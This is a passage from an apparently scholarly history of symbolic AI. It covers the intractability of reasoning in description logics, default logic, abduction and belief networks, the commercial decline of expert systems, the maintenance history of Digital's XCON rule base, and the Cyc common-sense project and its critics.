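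The exact term for such a problem is co-NP-hard, because "no" is the answer that is easy to check, since a single possible unhappy friend proves it. The difference doesn't matter much, because a polynomial method for a co-NP-hard problem would also yield one for every problem in NP. Brachman and Levesque's translation is more general than the one above and turns any question about whether one set of plain statements entails another into a question about two FL descriptions. In their 1984 paper, they call subsumption in FL co-NP-complete, which would mean that it is no harder than the hardest problems in co-NP. In their 1985 revision, they claim only that it is at least as hard as those problems.

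They described the jump from FL⁻ to FL as a "computational cliff". Subsumption stays fast with some other additions that look at least as risky. For example, a designer can add to FL⁻ an operator for "at least" a given number and another for chaining relations together, which makes it possible to describe a person with at least two grandchildren. Such operators can also save a lot of writing. In first-order logic, stating that the Milky Way has a hundred billion stars requires stating that each star differs from every other, which takes a sentence with about 10²² parts.

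### What incomplete knowledge costs

Levesque and Brachman traced much of the difficulty to incomplete knowledge. If someone records only that Sue's parent is either Bill or George, a program may have to reason through both cases.

In lecture slides dated 2005, Brachman and Levesque illustrate this with school algebra. If *x* + 2*y* = 4 and *x* − *y* = 1, subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3*y* = 3, so *y* = 1. A program can solve *n* equations this way in about *n*³ steps. But if we know only that *x* − *y* = 1 and that either *x* + 2*y* = 4 or 3*x* − *y* = 7, the program has to solve two systems. The first gives *y* = 1 and the second gives *y* = 2, so *y* is positive either way. With two such either-or statements there are four systems to solve, and with thirty there are 2³⁰, or about a billion.

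At a billion steps a second, a computer can solve one system of thirty equations in 27 millionths of a second. Solving a billion of them takes about eight hours, and with forty alternatives it would take more than two years. Each system is quick to solve, but there are too many of them. A better program may be able to rule out many cases at once instead of trying every one, but nobody has found a program that always avoids this explosive growth in running time.

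People don't seem to cope with this much better. Levesque and Brachman observed that people can reason with very incomplete knowledge when they have to, but apparently only by treating the task as a logic puzzle. Someone reading a geography book seldom keeps track of several alternatives at once. Levesque and Brachman suggested studying which kinds of gap people handle easily, since a language limited to those gaps might be both useful and fast to reason with.

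They saw databases, Horn rules, frames and full first-order logic as different positions on the same tradeoff, with none best for everything, so they did not conclude that everyone should use the simplest language. They admired James Allen's system for reasoning about time because Allen stated clearly which facts about time it could not represent and what speed he gained in return. Their own KRYPTON system combined full first-order logic with a separate, faster component for descriptions. But they thought it naive to write down a theory in first-order logic and expect a theorem prover and a few good heuristics to make it practical later. They were criticizing the approach that Patrick Hayes and others had taken to common sense.

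### How far a worst-case theorem reaches

The theorem that subsumption in FL is intractable concerns only the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial method, no program can correctly answer the subsumption question for *every* pair of FL descriptions in polynomial time. Any correct program must therefore be slow on some pairs, but those pairs may be rare, or so contrived that nobody would write them. Levesque and Brachman accepted that a theorem prover may work well on a wide range of questions. They objected that nobody could describe an average question, so a designer could promise only that the program would probably work.

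The theorem also concerns how the time grows as descriptions get longer. An exponential method may be fast enough for descriptions with a dozen parts, and a polynomial one may be too slow if the exponent is high. The theorem doesn't apply to programs that sometimes give up or make mistakes, and it depends on the common but unproved belief that some problems in NP have no polynomial method. The undecidability of first-order logic doesn't depend on that belief, but it is also a result about programs that must answer every question.

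A complexity result alone can't show that slow reasoning held back a particular system. We would also need to know which questions its users asked and how long the answers took. Modern solvers quickly solve many large instances of NP-hard problems. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil also objected that languages restricted enough to be fast were too weak for practical work.

### Nebel's result on BACK and KANDOR

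FL was a language for studying the problem, but two real systems had the same cliff. Bernhard Nebel showed this in 1988 in *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK*, which analysed the description language of BACK, a system developed at the Technical University of Berlin. His proof also covered a system called KANDOR.

The part of BACK's language that he studied adds two features to FL⁻ but doesn't include RESTR. The first is operators for "at least" and "at most" a given number. The second is relations that are special kinds of another relation, as "cook" and "driver" are special kinds of "employee". Subsumption stays fast with either feature alone but becomes intractable with both.

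Suppose a description fits anyone who employs a cook, a gardener and a driver, and one person may do several of these jobs. The cook must have a child who owns at least two cats, the gardener must have a child who owns at most one cat, and the driver must have at most one child. The same person can do any two of the jobs. Nobody can do all three, because being both cook and gardener requires two different children, and the driver can have only one. So everyone who fits the description has at least two employees, even though that isn't stated in the description. A program that checks only whether each pair of jobs is compatible will miss this.

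With many jobs, it becomes very hard to work out the smallest possible staff. Nebel proved this by a translation from set splitting, an NP-hard problem. The problem is like deciding whether guests can be seated at two tables so that no group on a given list sits entirely at one table. In Nebel's translation, each guest becomes a job, each table becomes an employee, and each group becomes a set of jobs that no single employee can hold together. Two employees are enough if a seating exists; otherwise, anyone who fits the description must have at least three. A program that could quickly test whether "has at least three employees" subsumes the description would therefore solve the seating problem quickly. The numbers in the translated descriptions stay small, so the difficulty doesn't come from large quantities.

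Peter Patel-Schneider, who developed KANDOR, had conjectured that its fast algorithm drew all the correct conclusions about its descriptions. Nebel's proof shows that this is impossible unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. He also reports that KANDOR gave incorrect answers on descriptions similar to those in the proof. BACK used a fast method that missed some conclusions, as did KL-ONE, the earlier system on which BACK and KANDOR were based. KL-ONE's builders had a working subsumption test before anyone had defined subsumption precisely. When other researchers defined it, they found that every subsumption the program reported was correct but that it missed some.

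Nebel concluded that complete reasoning would be intractable in any description language with reasonable expressive power, but he still considered such languages very useful. He described two responses to the problem. Patel-Schneider had proposed changing what the sentences mean, by using a logic with four truth values instead of two. A program can then quickly find everything that follows, but much less follows, and some of the lost inferences seem obvious to people. The other response was to keep the ordinary meaning and accept a program that can miss some inferences, as BACK's designers did. Nebel often preferred this for practical work. For example, he thought a program that generates English text was unlikely to miss an inference, and that a miss would not be a disaster.

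This is a sensible engineering choice, but it gives up the guarantee that Levesque and Brachman wanted. To predict what an incomplete program will conclude, a user has to know how the program works as well as what its sentences mean. One attraction of logic had been that users would only need to know what the sentences mean.

### The price of exceptions and uncertainty

Defaults, circumscription and probability were meant to let programs reason with exceptions and incomplete evidence. Levesque and Brachman noted in 1985 that defaults made reasoning even harder in the best formal accounts of them, such as Raymond Reiter's, although one might expect a program to save effort by falling back on what is usually true when it can't settle a question.

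The number of possible extensions is one reason. The Nixon diamond has two, so a knowledge base with thirty people who are both Quakers and Republicans has 2³⁰, again about a billion. A program can deal with each of these people separately, but in general defaults interact. Thomas and Vollmer explain in their survey, *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, that *n* defaults can produce any number of extensions from zero to 2ⁿ.

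Each extension is also hard to check. A default applies only if nothing contradicts it, and checking this may require searching for an assignment of true and false that satisfies everything the program has accepted so far. One NP-hard search can therefore contain another. Gottlob (1992), in *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics*, and Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, independently proved that this nesting can't be avoided in general, given the usual assumptions about complexity. Even a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly would have no polynomial-time method for finding out whether a conclusion holds in some extension. Stillman showed that this holds even for the simplest defaults, in which the program assumes exactly what it then concludes, as in the rule that a rowboat can cross the river.

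Circumscription has the same problem in another form. In ordinary logic, a program can quickly check whether a given assignment satisfies a set of plain statements. Circumscription also requires it to check that no other model is more normal, which is co-NP-complete. Eiter and Gottlob (1993) proved in *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are PI-P2-Complete* that deciding whether a sentence is true in all the most normal models is as hard as deciding whether it holds in every extension of a default theory.

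All these results are about plain statements, and defaults make reasoning harder. In first-order logic, a systematic search eventually finds every proof. But to apply a default, a program has to establish that the opposite has no proof, and no procedure can always do that.

Horn rules allow fast reasoning on their own, but Thomas and Vollmer report that adding defaults to them makes it NP-complete to decide whether an extension exists at all. Circumscription makes reasoning with Horn rules co-NP-complete. Some combinations stay fast, but the restrictions can be severe. For example, reasoning with defaults is fast if the system uses only Horn rules without negative statements. Nothing can then contradict a default, so it works like an ordinary rule and there is no way to record an exception.

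Another repair was to let programs infer explanations, as people do when they see an empty soda cup and conclude that someone drank the soda. Logicians call this abduction. In medical diagnosis, a typical case, the doctor looks for a set of diseases that accounts for all the findings. INTERNIST-1 covered more than 500 diseases, which form about 125,000 pairs and nearly 21 million groups of three. In *The computational complexity of abduction*, Bylander, Josephson and colleagues (1992) showed that finding the most plausible combination that explains everything is NP-hard in general. In *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, Selman and Levesque (1990) had already found that a single subtask makes both explanations and default extensions hard to compute.

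Restricting the language didn't make abduction much easier. Nordh and Zanuttini (2005), in *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard*, classified the languages an author could use to describe the field in plain statements. Unless P = NP, abduction is fast only in languages that let the author state little more than that something is true or false, or that two statements agree or disagree.

Reasoning with probabilities had a similar problem. Belief networks greatly reduced the number of probabilities that experts had to supply, but a program still has to calculate with them. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that calculating an exact probability in such a network is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this is essentially because a network can represent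 the search for a satisfying assignment. One way to build such a network is to give each plain statement a node that is true with probability one half. Further nodes combine these with "and", "or" and "not", using only the probabilities 0 and 1. The last node is true when all the sentences are true, so its probability is above zero only if some assignment satisfies them all.

The table compares these kinds of reasoning with ordinary logic. The rows on default logic and circumscription are for plain statements only.

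| Kind of reasoning | Question for the program | Difficulty in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of plain statements | Does a sentence follow? | Co-NP-complete: no known method is always polynomial | Levesque and Brachman |
| First-order logic | Does a sentence follow? | Undecidable: no program always stops with the right answer | Levesque and Brachman |
| Default logic | Does a conclusion hold in some extension, or in all of them? | One NP-hard search inside another | Gottlob |
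| Circumscription | Is a sentence true in all the most normal models? | One NP-hard search inside another | Eiter and Gottlob |
| Abduction | What is the most plausible full explanation? | NP-hard | Bylander and colleagues |
| Belief networks | What is the exact probability? | NP-hard | Cooper |

None of the four repairs is easier in the worst case than the logic of plain statements, and as far as anyone knows, all four can be harder. Nordh and Zanuttini found that abduction, like default reasoning, can require one NP-hard search inside another in some languages. In a belief network like the one described above, the number of assignments that satisfy the sentences can be calculated from the exact probability of the last node. According to Huggins, computer scientists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding out whether one exists. A researcher who added defaults to handle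 exceptions to strict rules got a better description of the world but a harder computation. MYCIN's certainty factors took little computation by comparison, since the program only had to apply a short formula once for each rule. The builders achieved that speed by treating the findings as independent.

Belief networks are a partial exception, because a program that calculates probabilities can settle for an approximate answer. Huggins describes a 1993 proof by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that even guaranteeing an answer within a given margin of error is NP-hard in general. But in 1997 they identified an important class of networks in which random sampling gives reliable approximations in polynomial time. The main condition is that the probability of an event must not vary too much with its causes. If a finding has a probability of 0.8 in patients with a disease and 0.2 in everyone else, the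 ratio is 4, which is easily small enough. If the finding never occurs without the disease, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. The leak probabilities in the QMR network keep such ratios finite. A rule with no exceptions corresponds to a probability of 0 or 1, so networks are hardest to calculate with when they represent strict logical rules.

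## Whether more knowledge would have helped: XCON and Cyc

When an expert system fails on a case that its rules don't cover, the obvious remedy is to add a rule. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that enough additions, if they were general enough, would make programs fail gradually instead of suddenly. Engineers who maintained large rule bases worried that every new rule was one more to check, and to change when the facts changed. Two long projects bear on this disagreement. XCON configured Digital's computer orders, and Cyc was Lenat's attempt to write common sense down by hand. But many expert systems disappeared in the late 1980s along with the companies that sold them, and one explanation has little to do with the knowledge in the programs.

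### How the boom ended

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh blames the decline of expert systems on a shortage of skills. He compares them with relational databases, which store data in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that some people thought impractical. After impressive laboratory prototypes, start-ups with university connections sold both as software platforms. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, but the market for expert-system software did not last. According to Haigh, most companies struggled to build up the staff they needed to use it well. They had bought it to automate expertise, but had to hire new experts to maintain it while a shortage of AI specialists was driving up wages.

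Databases need upkeep too, but theirs was affordable and the upkeep of rule-based programs wasn't. A likely reason is that a clerk can add a customer to a database without knowing how it works, and the new entry doesn't change what the old ones mean. A new rule, however, can change what the program does with the old rules, so adding one safely takes someone who understands both the subject and the program.

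The boom had also depended on governments. After Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, Feigenbaum campaigned for a national plan in the United States, warning that Japan might overtake the country in computing as it had in television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised military uses such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and the European Community had their own programmes. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week.

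At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which DARPA's vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation project came to nothing, every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. Much of it happened. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards high-performance machines. Haigh lists budget cuts as a contributing cause, but also says that several of the projects had disappointed. So funding fell partly because of technical failures, though these were mostly in vision and robotics, not in programs that checked orders.

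In a later column, *Between the Booms*, Haigh reports that investors then stopped funding AI start-ups, while some development groups inside companies carried on under other names. In the 1990s firms sold the same basic idea, automating a process by applying encoded rules, as "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Research grants became harder to get, which fits Senator's observation in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial busts in AI also affect research funding. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses.

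Popular histories usually present this as the second AI winter, after one from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes the earlier winter in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). The membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers at the time, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than that of its parent organisation. Repeated collapses might suggest a permanent flaw in AI's methods, but a single collapse after a surge of public funding looks more like an ordinary bubble. Membership figures measure interest, though, not whether the programs worked, and Haigh allows that the few laboratories with large military contracts may have suffered in the 1970s.

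Companies were still reporting new expert systems while the vendors of expert-system tools were failing. Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter, reported in a review of 1989 that buyers had been growing more confident for three years. They had built a few systems and found that the technology worked, although most of their data-processing departments were still sceptical. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* lists 440 systems in use, and 97% of the publications it draws on appeared after the start of 1986, but it includes only systems that somebody thought worth writing about. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles. A blogger who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s recalls in *AI memories* that the business never became very large but attracted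 undue attention.

### XCON's growing rule base

Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind and each order had to be configured anew. Its several attempts to automate this work with conventional programs had failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes the early history of the rule-based program that succeeded, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON. His prototype took one person about three months to build and had about 250 rules, enough for simple orders. From its mistakes on complicated orders, he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

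AI researchers used the term "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts and into a program. McDermott would run an order through the program, show the result to an expert and ask what was wrong. The experts could apparently recall much of what they knew only when they saw a mistake it would have prevented. Each mistake usually led to a rule that corrected it and several more for related situations. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. It turned out that they had left things out, and the next version used rules for those parts instead.

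According to Haigh, Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions. XCON passed that number in its first year. *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an article by the Digital engineer Polit, describes XCON's later growth, as does *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), a study by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

| Date | Number of rules | Stage of the program | Source |
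|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Version that Digital tested on 50 orders | McDermott |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten version | McDermott |
| December 1980 | About 850 | Added a second VAX model, floor layouts and customers' special requirements | McDermott |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | Digital's own staff took over maintenance | Polit |
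| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some other machines | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year | Soloway and colleagues |

The number of rules in the table fell only once, when McDermott and his colleagues rewrote XCON in a newer version of the rule language. (The 772 rules that McDermott reported for June 1980 in his earlier paper presumably belonged to the old version.) A direct translation would have taken a few weeks, but they reworked the program because piecemeal additions had left a lot of repetition. This took about four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected, and removed about 300 rules and added about 50. About half of the discarded rules had become unnecessary because the new version didn't need to test whether a goal had been reached, or could look up a component's description once and keep it. The other half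 had been redundant or too specific. McDermott concluded that knowledge of this kind has to be added piece by piece, that the result becomes convoluted and hard to follow, and that XCON would probably need rewriting again.

The piecemeal method also made it easy to add rules. In the second half of 1980, McDermott and his colleagues added about 350. Some of these let the program configure an order to suit one customer's needs, which nobody had planned for, and the existing rules needed almost no changes. Van Melle had expected this kind of modularity in MYCIN. But modularity didn't keep McDermott's program easy to understand after thousands of additions.

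Only about 100 of those 350 rules supplied knowledge that the program should already have had. The other 250 gave it new work to do. One addition came after a factory complained that XCON always completed incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for building it. But when a factory received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a diagram that included the missing parts. The program's rules about computers were correct, but it lacked information about how the factory worked. A large amount of general common sense would probably not have supplied that.

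### Did more rules make XCON reliable?

At the factories, an employee checked each of XCON's diagrams before anyone built the machine. Between May and December 1980, the factories reported problems with about 40% of orders. McDermott attributes these reports in roughly equal parts to five causes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, mistakes in the order as typed in, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. On those figures, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders, and wrong component descriptions another 8%.

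After the successful trial in late 1979, many people at Digital had expected at least 90% of orders to come out right. The trial had turned up 12 mistakes in 50 orders, also 24%, and McDermott had corrected all of them. The two figures match partly by luck, because the average order had become more complicated and the program had changed. But the match does show that correcting the mistakes in 50 orders is little guarantee that the program will get the next few hundred right. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

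These failures resemble a mild form of brittleness. The program made mistakes just outside the cases its builders had tried, and an employee had to notice them. But adding rules worked for XCON within its field, because every order concerned a known range of computers and parts, and engineers could keep finding gaps and filling them. Polit called the 1984 program dependable and far superior to the one delivered in 1980. XCON's performance was satisfactory when Soloway and colleagues examined it in 1987.

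Speed was also less of an obstacle than it might have been. The average order took about 2.5 minutes of computing time at the end of 1979 and about 15 minutes a year later, after Digital moved the program to a slower machine. Engineers expected to cut this to about 1.5 minutes by rewriting the inference engine in another programming language, without simplifying the rules.

The remaining problem was keeping XCON up to date. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON was becoming harder and harder to modify, and that Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make XCON's successor easier to maintain. If half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, about 60 changed each week. Many of these changes were unavoidable because Digital kept bringing out new products, and no knowledge base can contain the specifications of a disk drive that hasn't been designed yet. In this respect,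 upkeep is a separate problem from missing common sense, because even a program with common sense would need someone to tell it about the new disk drive.

### What upkeep cost and what it saved

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers Digital first assigned to XCON were mostly not AI specialists, and they needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, where McDermott worked, before they could manage alone. Digital then set up a training programme with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. It was meant to produce people who could support the company's existing systems rather than researchers.

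Haigh reports that Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989, and that it boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. A lower estimate of $25 million also appears often. Even at a generous $200,000 a year each, the staff would have cost about $12 million a year, less than half the lower estimate. So the expense made sense for Digital if its figures were roughly right.

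There is reason to be careful with those figures because they come from Digital, which sold computers to AI laboratories and had gained a reputation as a leader in AI because of XCON. The size of the saving also depends on the alternative. Digital could have gone on employing people to configure orders, or it could have offered fewer combinations of parts, which would have made any configuration program less valuable.

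XCON is good evidence that a useful expert system can be expensive to maintain, and that a large company may still find it worthwhile. A smaller company with fewer orders would have saved less but needed many of the same skills. This supports Haigh's explanation of why so few other companies followed Digital's example. XCON can't show whether broader knowledge would have fixed brittleness, because it was used only for computer orders.

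### What became of the other early systems

One famous program might be unusual, so it helps to look at others. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving. The market was also only about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

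Gill concluded that most of the short-lived systems fell out of use mainly for managerial reasons, not because they had failed technically or economically. Users didn't accept a system, its developers left, the company had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or its priorities changed. Two of these reasons closely match Digital's experience. When the person who wrote the rules leaves, the company loses the person who can change them, and if half the rules go out of date every year, as XCON's did, the program is soon useless.

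This is the best evidence that organisations ended the boom, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Users may reject a program because it threatens their jobs, or because they stopped trusting it after a few absurd answers on unusual cases. A survey could count both as a lack of acceptance. A system can also meet its technical objectives and still be brittle if its sponsors set those objectives for ordinary cases. For example, MYCIN met a demanding standard in its meningitis trial, but its advice on cholera would have been dangerous.

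A survival rate of one third is also hard to judge without knowing how many conventional business programs of the same age were still in use. Companies replace conventional software too, often for reasons unrelated to its quality. A fair comparison would track both kinds over the same five years and include the cost of updating each. The systems came from a catalogue of commercial applications, so they were probably more prominent than average, and less prominent ones may have lasted for a shorter or longer time.

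### Cyc's method

Cyc came much closer to testing the breadth argument. Its builders wanted to capture the knowledge that everyone has and that is too obvious to state in an encyclopedia, rather than the knowledge of one expert. For example, people stay dead once they die, and a glass of water should be carried upright. Lenat and his colleagues wrote this knowledge as sentences in a language based on first-order logic, with additions for defaults and for statements about other statements. An inference engine could then combine these sentences with more specialised facts.

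The project soon ran into inconsistencies. The rule that unsupported objects fall holds in a kitchen but not in a space station. In biology, vampires don't exist, but a program reading *Dracula* has to accept that Dracula is a vampire. If an undivided knowledge base includes the claims from both contexts, it contradicts itself and entails every statement.

Cyc's builders therefore divided the sentences into contexts, which they called microtheories. A simple example with three contexts shows how this works:

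1. The most general context contains facts that hold nearly everywhere, for example that a cup is a solid object.
2. A "kitchen" context inherits those facts and adds that unsupported solid objects fall.
3. A "space station" context inherits the same general facts but adds that unsupported solid objects float.
4. When someone asks what will happen if an astronaut lets go of a cup, the program has to answer within one context. In the space station it uses the general facts and the rule about floating, and ignores the kitchen.

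The two rules about falling are in separate contexts, so they can't produce a contradiction. An author can also write "unsupported objects fall" without listing every exception, which helps with the qualification problem. But a person or another rule has to choose the right context for each question, and that choice may itself take common sense. Dividing knowledge this way also makes it harder to answer questions that cross contexts, as in McCarthy's example of taking a horse to a child's birthday party. The program has to combine facts from several contexts and check that none of them depends on an assumption that fails in the new situation.

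Haigh says Lenat's grand vision did not materialise partly because it was difficult to build a single consistent knowledge base. Contexts reduce that difficulty, because only the sentences that a program uses together have to be consistent, but deciding where each sentence belongs still takes work.

### How large Cyc became

Haigh cites an estimate by Lenat that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, ten times the figure Lenat and Feigenbaum gave in 1987. The estimates have somewhat different targets, but such a large gap suggests that nobody had a firm basis for planning.

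By Lenat's account in 1995, Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work, and its staff had written roughly a million axioms about some 100,000 concepts. The project had moved to a private company, Cycorp, in 1994, when the research consortium that started it was breaking up. The title of Lenat's 2022 history of the project puts the number of rules at 30 million.

It is less clear how much money and labor went into Cyc. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the consortium MCC. That is hard to reconcile with Lenat's figure, since 400 people would do 100 person-years of work in three months. Haigh's numbers may describe all of MCC, which had many other projects.

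The number of rules is also a poor measure of breadth. A rule that every animal has a mother is useful far more often than a rule that a particular street is in Austin. One frame can contain many facts, so 30 million rules may be about as much knowledge as the million frames Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind. If so, Cyc eventually reached the size they thought would make a significant difference, though it took decades longer than they had planned.

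They had also expected the work to become easier. Once the program knew enough to understand ordinary text, it was supposed to learn most of the rest by reading, with people helping when it got stuck. This is the most testable part of their proposal, because it predicts that reading will eventually take over from hand-coding. That did not happen in the decade they had allowed. Lenat's supporters can reply that the program needed more knowledge than he thought, but unless they estimate how much, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

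### Tests, uses and critics

Outsiders have had few chances to test Cyc. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the project in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions. He got through only a few, and found large gaps in what the program could answer. This was one visit, when Cyc had about a thirtieth as many rules as it has now. The visit was informative because nobody had prepared Cyc for his questions, and brittleness concerns the questions that builders don't foresee.

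In 2003, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen ran a more formal comparison. It paid three teams to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, then tested their programs on new questions like those in American advanced school exams. One team, Cycorp, could also use its general knowledge base, but its program did no better than the other two. If general knowledge made it much easier to add a new subject, we would expect Cycorp to have had some advantage. But school chemistry is a narrow field with exact rules, and exam questions rarely depend on everyday knowledge, such as that people dislike being wet. The result is therefore much weaker evidence against the claim that broad knowledge helps in unexpected situations than against the claim that it helps everywhere.

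Cyc has also had practical uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped medical researchers turn questions in English into exact searches for suitable patients. A paying customer is some evidence that Cyc was useful, but not that it had common sense, since XCON was useful without common sense and MYCIN could have been.

When Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus reviewed research on common-sense reasoning in 2015, they noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents and abilities. Despite the extraordinary amount of work that went into Cyc, this leaves open whether more knowledge would have helped. An experimenter could test this by running the same inference engine with a tenth of the knowledge base, then half, then all of it, on questions chosen by people who had never seen Cyc. The experimenter would record how often the answers were wrong, how absurd the wrong ones were,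 and whether the program gave any warning. If Lenat and Feigenbaum were right about the plateau with gentle slopes, absurd errors made without warning should become rarer as the knowledge base grows.

Without such a test, several explanations of Cyc's limited success remain possible. McCarthy thought the obstacle was probably the way the knowledge was represented, in which case new ideas about time, action and context would help more than another million entries. Dreyfus thought that much of the background could not be written down. A supporter of Lenat could say that the project was still too small, or that the program lacked a good way to learn. Cyc is a single project with no control, and its record fits all of these explanations, so it is strong evidence only against the optimistic schedule of 1987.

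Lenat did not regard Cyc as a failure. In a paper written with Marcus in 2023, the last year of his life, he argued that trustworthy AI still needs explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning that people can inspect. But he now wanted to combine Cyc with language models, which could suggest new statements for Cyc and have their output checked by it. Under this proposal, programs would still need broad knowledge, but people would write much less of it by hand.

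Speech recognition had already given researchers a reason to separate those two ideas. Lenat and Feigenbaum had supported the breadth argument with sentences that a program can't interpret without facts about the world. Haigh recalls another pair from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse them correctly, a program seemed to need the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. In *Between the Booms*, he describes how a group at IBM avoided writing such facts down. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek and his colleagues used large amounts of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another, and used these estimates to guess which word a speaker had said. Much of their text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases.

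By 1984 the IBM system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. By about 1992, statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. Haigh says that if researchers had waited for someone to encode the background knowledge systematically, they would still be waiting for usable speech recognition. The IBM system's success shows that the examples that seemed to require a hand-built Cyc needed only some source of information about how people use words, which a large body of text could provide with far less labour. It doesn't prove that word statistics can replace common sense, because the system didn't have to explain a sentence or act on it.

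## Whether the complexity results stopped working systems

The theorems about intractable reasoning could explain why a program was too slow to use, but not why MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline for cholera. MYCIN reached that advice by applying its rules, with no difficult search, so a faster computer would have given the same advice sooner.

Production rules like MYCIN's took little computation. Rules that change the facts, as XCON's did, can be slower because one rule can trigger another without end. But XCON almost never had to search. The known errors of MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and XCON were wrong or missing answers, not late ones. Intractability therefore can't be the main reason expert systems were brittle.

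Complexity could still be an indirect reason expert systems fell short, if builders chose simple rules because richer languages were too slow. There is little sign of that with MYCIN, whose builders chose rules partly because doctors found them easy to follow. The theorems matter more for McCarthy's proposal to state common sense in logic.

### What restricted languages could not define

Levesque and Brachman had concluded that a general-purpose system should leave out of its language anything that could make reasoning slow. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, accepted the tradeoff but thought this was the wrong response to it. Patil had worked on a project to rebuild ABEL, a program that explained disorders of the body's salts and acidity, in NIKL, a restricted language descended from KL-ONE. Many concepts the project needed could not be defined in NIKL.

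One example is essential hypertension, high blood pressure that is not due to any known cause, such as kidney disease or a drug. Defining it requires "not", which NIKL lacked. Another is a person at risk for infection, meaning someone in contact with a person who is infected or at risk. That definition requires "or" and refers to itself. Doyle and Patil give similar examples from outside medicine, including people who may legally work in the United States, the eldest person in a group, and a progressive tax.

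NIKL let an author declare that two concepts don't overlap and together cover a third, but the part of the program that compared definitions ignored these declarations. If an author used them to define "unhappy" as every emotional state other than "happy", the program merged "unhappy" with "emotional state".

An author could still enter a concept without defining it, but the program could not work out what belonged under it, so a person had to state each case. In the ABEL project, the program could classify fewer than a third of the concepts. The restrictions were not the only reason, because some of the other concepts were natural kinds, like "dog", that nobody can define exactly in any language.

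The restrictions also made it harder to share work. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, were originally similar enough to use the same text generator. When different people translated them into NIKL, they invented different workarounds for what NIKL couldn't express, which made the two knowledge bases incompatible.

Doyle and Patil objected to a second restriction. Systems of this kind compared concepts using only their definitions. "Treatable disease" is easy to define as a disease that has a treatment. But the fact that penicillin treats syphilis isn't part of the definition of syphilis, so such a system would not list syphilis as treatable.

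### Usefulness instead of the worst case

Doyle and Patil would let Levesque and Brachman's robot interrupt its reasoning program rather than wait for an answer, much as a person can stop a computation that takes too long. They thought designers should judge a reasoning program by its expected utility, which is the benefits of its answers minus their drawbacks, averaged over the situations in which people use it.

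Suppose users have 100 questions, and each prompt answer saves ten minutes. A program with a restricted language can express only 30 of the questions but answers all 30 promptly, saving 300 minutes. A program with a richer language answers 95 promptly and gets stuck on five, wasting an hour each time. It saves 950 minutes and loses 300, for a net saving of 650 minutes, so it is more useful. If a late answer could kill a patient, the restricted program might be the better choice. Doyle and Patil thought such applications were rare and should have their own designs.

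They also suggested limiting risky operators instead of banning them. People can understand nested clauses, but only to a depth of three or four. Similarly, a knowledge base might allow a few short "or" statements and still be fast.

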